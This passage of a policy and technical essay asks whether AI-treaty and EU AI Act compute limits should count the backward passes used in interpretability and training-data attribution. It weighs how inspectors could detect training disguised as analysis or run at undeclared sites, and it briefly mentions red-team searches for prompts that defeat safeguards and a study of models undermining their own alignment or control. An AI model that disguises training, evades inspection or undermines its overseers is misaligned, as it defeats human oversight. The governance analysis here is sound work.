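The 10²³ FLOP ban on post-training is the relevant one for analysis. Both drafts classify any training run after pre-training, and any training of a model that existed before the agreement, as post-training. If backward passes counted, analysing a finished model would be post-training, and a lab with a 70-billion-parameter model would reach the ban at 357 billion tokens instead of 3.6 trillion. Scher and colleagues chose the lower limit because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴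 FLOP by mid-2025, and had released many of them openly. Governments can't stop people from using those models, but they can prevent large modifications. This reasoning doesn't justify limiting analysis, because analysis doesn't modify the model.

Small operators can already do some work without crossing the reporting threshold. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the threshold was set high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. On optimistic assumptions about efficiency, sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

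Training-data attribution is the main exception. Computing a weight gradient for every example in the training data of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the same as training the model. That is 380 times the post-training limit, and even a 1% sample would exceed it. A rule that counted backward passes would ban this research, but under Article II it isn't training, however much compute it uses.

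The thresholds may also fall. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability level drops about threefold each year, and expects newer data to show a faster decline. If negotiators lowered the reporting threshold threefold each year, the allowance of 36 billion tokens would shrink to 4 billion in two years. A parameter-update test would keep analysis outside the rule however low the threshold went.

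### When the update is invisible or happens elsewhere

The main objection to the test is that inspectors may never see a parameter update, because it is such a small part of the computation and can happen at another site.

Updates can leave physical traces. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports that a single update can remain observable in a recording even with inference on either side of it, at least in the configurations the researchers studied. A stronger reply is that inspectors can collect much more evidence than the definition of training mentions. Scher and colleagues define training by its effect on parameters, but their agreement lets inspectors monitor everything the chips do:

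- Operators must keep any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s in a declared facility.
- Inspectors may install cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun declared work to check the operator's description.
- For training runs above 10²² FLOP, the developer must give inspectors access to the code and data, and must supply copies of the model on request.
- If inspectors can't get enough assurance that the chips are doing only permitted work, the operator has to turn them off.

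With these powers, inspectors do not have to catch an update in progress. An operator who declares attribution on a frozen model must supply results that inspectors can reproduce with that model. Training would be hard to disguise as attribution, because each update changes the weights used in the next backward pass. After a few updates, the recorded results would no longer match a rerun with the declared weights.

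The case is weaker for small undeclared sites. The 16-chip limit makes it slow to run large numbers of backward passes in secret, but updating the parameters takes very little arithmetic. With the Adam optimizer, one update to a trillion-parameter model takes about 1.8 × 10¹³ FLOP. A single H100 at its rated speed could do that in a fiftieth of a second, although moving the numbers through memory would take longer. For undeclared sites, Scher and colleagues rely on intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

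The power to turn chips off could also undo some of the benefit for researchers. If inspectors could not reliably distinguish attribution from training, they could shut down a cluster that was doing only attribution. Until verification improved, the effect on its users would be the same as a ban on backward passes.

A presumption that the operator can rebut would make this burden explicit. Scher and colleagues already use a presumption about intent, under which unauthorized development above the limits "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence. A treaty could presume that any large job with backward passes is training unless the operator shows that the results can be reproduced with unchanged weights. Inspectors would then have a reason to examine a job if it used backward passes, but would decide whether it broke the rules by checking whether the parameters changed.

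## The case for exempting work by its purpose

A purpose exemption depends on why the developer ran a job, whereas counting backward passes or parameter changes depends on what the chips computed. Lawmakers first define the covered computation broadly, so that developers can't avoid the rule by moving work on a model into another activity. They then exempt work done to examine the model or make it safer. Gradient analysis could fall under the broad definition and still be exempt.

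The main argument for exempting work by its purpose is that a compute limit could otherwise discourage red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. If red-teaming counted toward the limit, a developer close to the limit could stay under it by testing less.

The clearest official example is the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explains how developers should estimate training compute under the EU AI Act. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they aren't binding because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

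The July 2025 text still appears to be current. The European Commission's download page listed no newer version in May 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two 2026 dates for the guidelines, but the rules it describes match the 2025 text. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated that October, reports that EU lawmakers amended the Act itself in 2026 to deal with problems such as missing technical standards.

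### What goes into the EU total

The European Commission uses two definitions of training compute. For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, it counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. It uses a broader cumulative total to decide whether a model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk. The EU therefore applies something close to a parameter-update test to smaller models, and adds a purpose exemption only for the largest.

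The broader total comes from recital 111 of the Act, part of the explanatory preamble. The recital includes computation for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before its release, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. Paragraph 119 of the guidelines makes this a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. They should also count any compute that directly contributes to parameter updates.

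The recital's wording depends on intention, while paragraph 119 depends mostly on effects. For example, a developer who fine-tunes a model to refuse criminal requests doesn't intend to make it more capable, but the work changes the model's parameters, so paragraph 119 includes it.

Paragraph 122 then lists examples of compute that developers may leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
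- "purely diagnostic processes" that don't make the model more capable, with red-teaming and model evaluations as examples
- work that improves capabilities "only through lessons learnt by humans"
- training the parent model used in distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning
- recomputing activations to save memory

The paragraph doesn't mention gradients or interpretability, but it lists evaluations and red-teaming only as examples. Attribution on a frozen model is diagnostic in the ordinary sense of the word, however many backward passes it takes. To be exempt, the work must also not contribute to better capabilities.

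Some developers may never need the exemption, because the European Commission lets them choose how to estimate total training compute. Analyzing a finished model adds no training tokens, so it isn't counted in an estimate based on the model's size and training data. A developer who estimates from chip use has to separate hours spent on analysis from those spent on training. Either estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%, in the developer's best judgement.

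### Requiring developers to justify the exemption

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose a broader definition and a stricter condition for exemption. They would count all the compute a developer spends on creating a model, including testing and abandoned versions. Developers could exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, provided it doesn't also make the model more capable. The paper's examples are filtering child sexual abuse material out of training data, fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests and testing for national security risks.

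The researchers acknowledge that safety work and capability work are hard to separate, and that developers often present capability work as safety work, a practice known as safetywashing. They would therefore require a developer claiming the exemption to give a rigorous justification that an auditor can check. The developer would include it in an itemized report, similar to the financial records that companies file with regulators, along with explanations of its estimates and other exemptions. Developers following the EU guidelines document their method, assumptions and uncertainties, but the annex contains no procedure for showing that a particular activity was diagnostic.

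The two exemptions would also cover different work. Refusal training counts toward the EU total, but Casper and colleagues would exempt it. For attribution, their rule depends more on motive. A study of why a model explains how to make weapons could be exempt, but the same analysis of why it fails at arithmetic probably wouldn't be, since its obvious use is to improve the model. The Commission's rule would probably exclude both studies from the total, as long as the results affected the model only through what staff learned from them.

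### Narrower counting and its loopholes

A developer can also keep analysis out of the total without a purpose exemption, by counting very little besides the final model's training. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, a 2024 brief from an association of large AI companies, takes this approach. It leaves out recomputed activations and discarded versions of a model, and accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%. It treats separately trained models as one only if the developer also trains them together, at least in part. If several variants of one model exceed a threshold, the developer reports only the best of them in each period, for example every six months.

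Casper and colleagues argue that several of these rules would let developers leave substantial parts of their work out of the count. Their example of the general problem is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model reported to have cost less than $6 million to develop. That figure left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model used as V3's teacher. If regulators accepted such figures, developers would have a reason to shift more of their spending into whatever the rules exempted.

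The table compares the three sets of rules. The first column of rules is for the EU's cumulative total.

| Activity | European Commission | Casper and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing activations | Leave out | Count | Leave out |
| Training versions that are later discarded | Not settled | Count | Leave out |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Leave out | Count, unless others released it openly | Not addressed |
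| Generating private synthetic data | Count, including discarded samples | Count | Not addressed |
| Red-teaming for risks to society | Leave out if purely diagnostic | Leave out with a justification | Not addressed |
| Fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests | Count | Leave out with a justification | Not addressed |

The criticism is weak for recomputation. Repeating the whole forward pass adds about a third to the arithmetic of training but produces the same model as storing the activations would, so excluding it from the count doesn't help anyone train a stronger model under the same limit. The Frontier Model Forum gives essentially this reason, and the Commission adopted the same exclusion.

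The criticism is stronger for discarded versions. If a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the best one, the reported compute under the Forum's rule would be a tenth of what the developer used, although choosing among ten probably improved the result. The European Commission rejects this reasoning for synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts because the selection required all of them. The annex doesn't directly address whether the same logic applies to whole models. The exemption for human lessons would cover a failed version that only taught the staff what to avoid, but choosing the best of ten finished models looks more like choosing the best samples.

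The EU total has a gap like the one in DeepSeek's figure, because developers may leave out the compute used to train a parent model. They would still have to count the compute the parent used to generate any private training data.

### An attribution study that ends in a report

If a developer uses gradients to find which parts of users' prompts lead a model to give dangerous medical advice, and produces only a report, the work is purely diagnostic and paragraph 122 excludes its compute from the EU total. Computing weight gradients for all of Llama 3.1 405B's training data would take nearly four times the EU threshold, but even that compute wouldn't count if the gradients were used only to explain the model.

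Whether the compute counts could depend on how the results are used. If engineers read the report and decided to drop a bad source of data from the next training run, the improvement would come from something people learned, and the compute would probably stay out of the total. If software used the attribution scores to choose training examples automatically, neither exemption would apply, because the analysis would no longer be purely diagnostic and would improve the model without anyone learning from it.

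### A red-team search that supplies training data

A second developer searches for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards and later trains the model to refuse them. Red-teaming is one of the Commission's examples of diagnostic work, so the search initially does not count toward the training compute total. The later training counts because it updates the model's parameters.

Once the prompts become training data, the search probably counts as well. Under paragraph 120 of the guidelines, the total for a model trained on synthetic data that isn't public should include the forward passes used to generate that data. An optimized prompt reasonably fits the description of synthetic data, and failed attempts would count too. The paragraph covers only forward passes, so the backward passes in a gradient-guided search would count only under the general rule about capabilities. A developer could object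 that learning to refuse requests isn't a capability, which might keep the backward passes out of the total, but paragraph 120 has no exception for safety data.

Under Casper and colleagues' approach, the search and the training could instead both be exempt if the developer showed that they only reduced risks. This protects safety work better, but the developer would have to prove that the training had no useful side effects, which may be hard. For example, training on difficult prompts could also make a model better at following instructions.

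The EU exemption for public data also gives the developer an incentive to publish the prompts, because the compute spent on generating them could then be excluded from the total. But publication would give attackers a list of working prompts.

Counting this computation would rarely affect a model's status, because the amounts of compute would usually be small. Suppose the developer makes 100,000 attempts on a model with 70 billion parameters, and each attempt runs a million tokens through a forward pass and a frozen-weight backward pass. The search would take about 2.8 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.3% of the EU threshold.

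### Interpretability research that improves training

In the third case, researchers use gradients to study how a model stores facts, and discover a way to train later models with half the compute. The diagnostic exemption doesn't clearly apply, because the work ended up improving capabilities. But the exemption for human lessons clearly applies, since one of the European Commission's examples is exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques.

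The compute therefore stays out of the total even though the research may have improved capabilities more than a large training run would. Leaving it out makes sense for measuring one model, since a discovery can benefit every later model and no formula could divide its compute among them. This exemption therefore doesn't depend on a safety purpose, and researchers who set out to make training cheaper would get the same treatment as those who made the discovery by accident.

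Casper and colleagues treat such research as a grey area. Their exemption for risk-reduction work wouldn't cover it, because it improved capabilities as a side effect, but they don't settle whether basic research counts as part of a model's development. They rely on the accounting report to show how each developer handled such cases.

The word "humans" could also cause difficulty. If an AI agent read the interpretability results and rewrote the training code, the improvement wouldn't come only through lessons learnt by humans. The compute might then count, although it wouldn't if an engineer had made the same discovery. The Commission says the list of exemptions may change as the technology evolves.

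### An exemption from a ban would carry more weight

All these exemptions affect how a developer adds up compute, not whether it may run a job. Under the AI Act, a developer whose model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The developer can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk despite its size. The Act bans some practices outright, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work, but training a model is not among the nine prohibited practices listed on the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*.

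A mistake about an accounting exemption therefore usually has limited consequences. If analysis adds 10% to a model's total, the exemption changes the outcome only for models with between about 9.1 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP of other compute. Larger models are over the threshold anyway, and their number may be growing. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite requests from experts and EU governments.

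The Commission can also correct mistakes later. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, have them recalled from the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if the model's compute total is below the threshold, so a developer who wrongly left out some compute might still face the extra duties.

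An exemption from a ban would decide whether a job could run. Suppose a treaty banned backward passes above 10²³ FLOP on existing models but exempted safety research, and a lab applied to run an attribution study of 10²⁵ FLOP. Inspectors would allow a training run 100 times over the limit if they accepted a false description of the job, and would stop the research if they rejected a true one. Under the EU rules, the same errors would change a number in a report. A ban would also give developers a much stronger reason to misuse the exemption.

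A purpose exemption would also be harder to apply under a ban because inspectors would have to decide before the job started, whereas a developer can estimate a model's total after the work is done, when it is clearer what the results were used for. Nobody could know in advance whether the red-team prompts would become training data, or whether the interpretability study would lead to a better training method. The treaty would need conditions on later use, such as a new approval before anyone trained on the results.

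The justification that Casper and colleagues propose would give inspectors something to check, but the developer would supply it, and a rival state would want independent evidence. Treaty drafters could make such evidence available by exempting only diagnostic work that leaves the weights unchanged, since inspectors could test that condition by rerunning the job. Inspectors would need to judge the job's purpose only when its results might be used in later training. Safety fine-tuning changes the weights, so it would need separate permission.

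## How much interpretability research depends on gradients

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained model produces its outputs. Many of their methods use gradients because a single backward pass can estimate the effect of every pixel, word and internal component at once. Without gradients, a researcher can change the components one at a time and rerun the model after each change. How much a rule against backward passes would hinder a study therefore depends on how many components the study has to test and how good the gradient-based estimates would have been, since some are poor.

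### Saliency maps

The method that requires the least computation is the saliency map, which takes one forward pass and one backward pass. A researcher runs a photograph through an image classifier, picks a class such as "dog" and computes the gradient of that class's score with respect to every pixel. If S is the score and xᵢ is a pixel, the map's brightness at that pixel is |∂S/∂xᵢ|. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented such maps and showed that they could help outline objects in photographs without a separately trained network.

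A saliency map can look convincing even when it reveals little about the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests:

- **Random weights.** The researcher replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. A map that reflects what the model learned should change a great deal.
- **Random labels.** The researcher trains a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it can't learn what the classes look like. Its maps should no longer highlight the parts of an image that identify the true class.

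Some popular methods produced much the same maps whatever the model or the training data. Adebayo and colleagues compare them to edge detection, which picks out the outlines in a picture without using a trained model. Only two of the tested methods fully passed the tests, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). For a handwritten zero, many methods produced a sensible-looking explanation even for a network that was trained on random labels and could only guess.

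Plain gradient maps did fairly well. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), they changed substantially as the weights became random, whereas maps that multiplied each gradient by the pixel's value kept showing the outline of the bird in the photograph. Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, but researchers would lose little if a law stopped them from using methods that fail it.

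The tests themselves could count as training under a legal definition based on parameter updates. Training a network on shuffled labels is still training, although the resulting model is useless. Randomizing a model's weights also changes its parameters, so a statute that referred to any "change" would cover it. The MIRI draft treaty would not cover randomization because it refers to a process that "optimizes" parameters.

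For images, researchers have had a substitute for gradients that needs only forward passes for as long as they have had saliency maps. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covers part of an image, reruns the classifier and records how the output changes. Covering each square of a 14-by-14 grid in turn takes 196 forward passes, about 100 times the compute of a saliency map, but this is practical for a small classifier.

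Another substitute is a separate network trained to mark the important regions. The maps in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) passed the random-weights test. They also passed a test in which researchers delete the pixels that a map marks as important and train new classifiers on the damaged images. Accuracy fell sharply, as it should if those pixels mattered. Once trained, a masking network needs only forward passes, but creating and checking it involves more training than the gradient method it replaces.

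### Integrated gradients

A plain gradient can be misleading when small changes to the inputs no longer change the output. Suppose a spam filter gives each message a score of a + 3b, up to a maximum of 4, where a and b are the counts of two suspicious phrases. A message that contains each phrase twice would score 8 without the limit, so it gets 4. A slight change in either count still gives 4, so both gradients are zero, even though the phrases caused the high score.

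Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a neutral baseline to the actual input. For a score f, an input x and a baseline x′, the attribution to feature i is:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the spam example, the baseline is a message with neither phrase. The score reaches its maximum halfway along the path. The gradients are 1 and 3 before that point and zero after it, so their averages are 0.5 and 1.5. Multiplying each average by 2, the increase in each phrase's count, gives attributions of 1 and 3. These add up to 4, the difference between the message's score and the baseline's. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives this equality as a general property of the method when the function is differentiable.

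Software approximates the integral by computing gradients at evenly spaced points along the path. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced the method, describes it as requiring "a few calls to the gradients operator". *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that, in practice, 20 to 300 points bring the result within 5% of the true value. Each point requires a forward and a backward pass, so the method takes about as much computation as 40 to 600 forward passes.

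Integrated gradients takes enough computation that forward-only methods can compete with it on short prompts. Deleting each word of a 100-word prompt in turn may take less computation, but a 1,000-word prompt needs 1,000 forward passes, about 2 to 25 times the computation of integrated gradients. The two methods can also give different results. In the spam example, deleting the first phrase leaves the score at its maximum of 4, because the second phrase is enough to reach it alone. Deleting the second phrase lowers the score to 2. Deletion therefore gives the phrases effects of 0 and 2, while integrated gradients gives 1 and 3.

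Integrated gradients also depends on the choice of baseline, and there is no settled rule for choosing one. With a black image as the baseline, a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero, even if it belongs to a black cat, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. The original paper argued for the method from axioms, and the 2018 survey repeats its claim that no other method satisfies them. Researchers later found counterexamples to that claim. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proved that the method is unique under other sets of axioms. The mathematical case is therefore sound, but it doesn't show that the axioms capture what people want from an explanation.

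### Attribution patching

Gradients save much more when researchers study a model's internal components, because there are so many of them. The standard forward-only method is activation patching. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use a pair of prompts in which a language model has to name the country for a city. One prompt gives Barcelona and the other Beijing. The method works as follows:

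1. Run both prompts and record the model's activations.
2. Run the Barcelona prompt again, but replace one component's activation with its value from the Beijing run.
3. Measure how much less likely the model is to answer "Spain".
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other component.

A large drop means the component helped produce the answer. In a model with 80 layers of 64 attention heads (units that move information between tokens), testing every head takes 80 × 64 = 5,120 forward passes for each pair of prompts.

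Attribution patching estimates all these effects together. It multiplies the difference between a component's two activations by the gradient of the output measure with respect to that component:

estimated effect = (activation in the Beijing run − activation in the Barcelona run) × gradient in the Barcelona run

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which together use about as much compute as three forward passes, or 1,700 times less than testing the heads separately.

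The estimate assumes the loss changes linearly with the activation. In the two-weight network from the beginning, an input of 2 gave an activation of 6, a loss of 4 and an activation gradient of −2. An input of 1 gives an activation of 3. Attribution patching predicts that swapping in this activation will raise the loss by (3 − 6) × (−2) = 6. Making the swap gives an output of 1.5 and a loss of 12.25, a rise of 8.25. The estimate is too low because the loss curve gets steeper as the output moves away from the correct answer.

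### How accurate the shortcut is

Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured how much computation each method needed to find the components with the largest true effects, including the computation used to confirm each candidate by activation patching. Attribution patching beat all the forward-only alternatives they tried. It was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated pieces of text than when they were carefully matched.

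They also found two reasons why the method misses important components. One is the problem in the spam example, where a component has a large effect but the gradient at its current value is close to zero. This often happens in attention, where a head may already give almost all its weight to one token. The other is cancellation, where a component pushes the answer up directly and down through later layers, and a small error in estimating either effect can make the total look close to zero.

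Their improved version, AtP∗, corrects for both. It recalculates the attention step exactly, which takes less compute than two forward passes, and it repeats the backward pass once for each layer with that layer's contribution removed. For the 80-layer model, this would take about as much compute as 85 forward passes, or one-sixtieth of the compute needed to test 5,120 heads. The researchers evaluated how well the methods ranked components, but not how accurately they estimated the size of each effect. They recommend checking the top candidates with ordinary forward passes.

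For larger components, the approximation can fail completely. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared it with activation patching on GPT-2 Large, an older language model, using the outputs of the model's MLP blocks, which process each token separately between attention steps. The correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.006. Replacing the gradients with coefficients from another technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, raised the correlation to 0.956 with the same number of passes. Kramár and colleagues had warned that estimates for whole layers might be less reliable, because swapping a large component changes the model more.

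Whether a law covers RelP could depend on its wording. The method propagates values backwards through the model, but these values aren't ordinary gradients. A statute that referred to any backward computation would cover RelP, while one that referred to computing gradients might not.

Later work has mostly refined the approximation. Edge attribution patching scores the connections between components, which researchers use to find circuits, the small parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that a single gradient underestimates a connection's effect where the output is locally flat, and that a version based on integrated gradients addresses this. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses that version throughout its experiments. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses it alongside RelP, because separate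 forward passes for every component would take too much compute in a large-scale study. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction that accounts for some of the curvature.

### What it would cost to test components separately

The table shows how long activation patching would take for one pair of 1,024-token prompts on a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers of 64 attention heads. The times are for the equivalent of one Nvidia H100 chip running at half its rated speed. Basic attribution patching would take less than a second in every row.

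| What the researcher tests | Forward passes | H100 time |
|---|---|---|
| Each MLP block | 80 | 23 seconds |
| Each attention head | 5,120 | 24 minutes |
| Each attention head at each token | 5.2 million | 17 days |
| Each connection between heads in different layers | 13 million | 6 weeks |
| Each MLP neuron at each token | 2.7 billion | 24 years |

The neuron count is Kramár and colleagues' figure for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. Rerunning only the layers after each patched component would roughly halve the times.

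A ban on backward passes would therefore do little harm to studies of whole layers, where activation patching takes little compute and the gradient estimate may be unreliable anyway. Studies of attention heads would become slower, with the computation for 1,000 pairs of prompts rising from about 14 minutes to 17 days, which a large company could manage more easily than a university group. Exhaustive studies of individual neurons would be impractical for anyone, since a single pair of prompts would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. The ban would still allow this computation, while forbidding one that approximates the answer with a billionth of the compute.

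Researchers can reduce the cost without gradients. Kramár and colleagues tested several ways of doing this:

- **Subsampling.** The researcher patches random sets of components and compares the average effect of the sets that include a given component with the average for those that don't.
- **Blocks.** The researcher patches fixed groups of components, then tests the members of the groups with the largest effects.
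- **Hierarchical search.** The researcher puts the blocks into larger groups and narrows the search in stages.

All of these methods did better than testing components one by one but worse than attribution patching. They rely on a group's effect being roughly the sum of its members' effects, which does not hold when components interact. Subsampling works best when a researcher wants average effects over many prompts, because each forward pass can use a different prompt. Kramár and colleagues also use subsampling to estimate how large an effect attribution patching could have missed.

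### Attribution graphs and the networks behind them

The methods above find components that matter, but they don't explain what those components do. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore train a second network to express the model's activations as a combination of features, most of which are inactive at any moment. Many of these features correspond to something recognizable, such as a particular word or topic. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations from these features, while a transcoder uses them to predict an MLP block's output from its input.

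Training the second network doesn't require a backward pass through the model under study. For *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic ran the original model forward on a large amount of text and stored its activations. They then trained a transcoder to reproduce the MLP outputs, with one penalty for errors and another for using too many features. Each training step changed the transcoder's parameters and left the original model's parameters fixed.

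A parameter-update test could therefore cover training a sparse autoencoder or transcoder, but it would not cover attribution patching. Under the MIRI draft treaty, coverage would depend on whether a network that only reconstructs another network's activations counts as "an AI". The EU's compute guidelines are more permissive, because they let developers exclude the training of auxiliary models.

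Training interpretability tools can take a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 2 million features takes 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP on Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and that training one with 5 million features takes 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOP on the 9-billion-parameter model. The larger run would take about 3,800 hours on one H100. They also trained transcoders with up to 30 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using about 16 billion tokens in the largest run. If that run used as much compute per feature and token as the larger Gemma run, it took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, well above the reporting threshold in the MIRI drafts.

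The researchers then use the transcoder to build an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influenced one another and the final answer. In one example, the model was given the N and had to complete an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". The graph showed separate paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for saying their first letters. Together, these features led the model to write "DAG".

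To calculate the connections, the researchers hold the attention patterns and some other non-linear parts of the model constant. Each feature's effect on later features is then linear, so the strength of a connection is the earlier feature's activity multiplied by a gradient. The software runs a backward pass from each active feature to find what influenced it. These passes account for most of the computation, which grows with the number of active features. With about 100 active features per token, a 50-token prompt has about 5,000 features and needs about as many backward passes, whereas attribution patching needs one.

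Gradients may be easier to replace here than in attribution patching, despite the larger number of backward passes. Because the connections are linear, a researcher could in principle push each feature's effect forward through the frozen model and measure its influence on every later feature. This would take roughly one forward pass for each earlier feature instead of one backward pass for each later feature, so the total would be similar. The researcher would mainly lose a shortcut that Ameisen and colleagues use for long prompts, where they start at the answer and trace only the most influential features.

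The graphs are also incomplete, because they show what information attention heads moved between tokens but not why. When the researchers replaced the MLP blocks of a small 18-layer model with the most accurate transcoder for it, the next token matched the original model's on only half of a set of non-trivial test prompts. The researchers therefore check the graphs by suppressing features and observing the effect, which requires only forward passes. On 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect.

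Other groups have taken up the method. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Decode and Goodfire. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a software library that generates attribution graphs for popular open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The library uses pre-trained transcoders, so its users may not need to train anything, but a ban on backward passes would still stop them from running it as written.

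### Tracing outputs back to training data

Training-data attribution depends on gradients more than any of these methods. An influence function estimates how the model's answer to a query would change if a given example were added to the training data. The basic formula is:

change in the query's loss ≈ −∇L(query)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(example)

The two ∇L terms are the weight gradients for the query and the training example. H, the Hessian, describes how the gradients change as the weights change. The earlier comparison of two training examples in the two-weight network used the same idea without H. A model with 8 billion parameters has a Hessian with 64 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

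*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used such an approximation on models with up to 52 billion parameters. It found that influential examples were related to the query more abstractly in larger models. It also found that an example's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order, which is a limitation in how models learn. But the study searched only a small part of the training data, according to *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024).

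Chang and colleagues searched all of it for an 8-billion-parameter model. Their method, TrackStar, processed 365 million passages containing 160 billion tokens:

1. Compute the weight gradient for each passage, covering every parameter except those that represent individual tokens.
2. Divide each number by the typical size of the gradient for that parameter, using statistics that the optimizer saved during training.
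3. Compress the result to 65,536 numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves how similar different gradients are.
4. Apply an approximate Hessian and scale every result to the same length.
5. Process each query in the same way and compare it with all the stored passages.

The compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes, whereas the full gradients would have taken up about 12 million. The researchers could reuse the compressed gradients, so they had to process the training data only once, however many queries they ran.

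That single pass still required about 6 × 8 billion × 160 billion = 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. The model had trained on the same text twice, so attribution took about half as much compute as training.

Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar, which uses gradients, with BM25, a standard text-search method that matches words and doesn't use the model. They used each method to look for the passages behind 5,415 factual answers. BM25 was much better at finding passages that stated the fact. Its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the top result is always correct, was 0.687, compared with 0.338 for TrackStar.

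But TrackStar was better at finding passages that affected the model. To measure this, the researchers took a single training step on each of the top 10 passages for every query, starting from the finished model each time. A step on one of TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for BM25. Some of the influential passages never mention the fact. For the statement that Disneyland is named after Walt Disney, TrackStar's top result was about a place called Gerlaw City, named after Robert Gerlaw. The model may have learned from it that places are often named after people, and text search can't detect that kind of influence.

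The training steps updated the model's parameters, even though their only purpose was to check the explanations. One comparison takes more than 54,000 of these steps, because it uses 10 passages for each of 5,415 queries. A strict parameter-update test with no size threshold would therefore allow TrackStar's very large search but prohibit the small experiment used to check its results.

Influence functions may also be less useful than these results suggest. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that they performed poorly on most of the tasks they tried. This was partly because the Hessian was approximate and partly because fine-tuning may not have reached a stable solution, which the theory assumes. Their more basic objection is that a change in a model's parameters doesn't necessarily produce a corresponding change in its behaviour.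 This objection applies less directly to TrackStar's single-step test, which measures the effect on the model's answer.

There is no good forward-only replacement. Chang and colleagues note that some of the best results come from training many copies of a model on different subsets of the data and comparing them, but this takes too much compute to do for a large model's full training data. It would also mean training new models instead of analyzing an existing one. Under a ban on backward passes, researchers would be left with text search and similar tools, which can find where a fact appears in the data but can't show whether the model learned it there.

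### What outside assessors use

The public evidence of dependence on gradients is weaker for safety audits than for research. Many outside evaluators have no access to a model's weights. When METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it two versions of the model and the model's unedited reasoning through an API, which lets users send requests and receive answers. Users can't run backward passes through an ordinary API, so a ban would not have affected this kind of testing.

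OpenAI has since allowed some assessors to work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Some of their work wouldn't necessarily require gradients:

- **Apollo Research.** Six people will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment or control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look at training, evaluations, internal use and whether the models' reasoning would reveal such behaviour.
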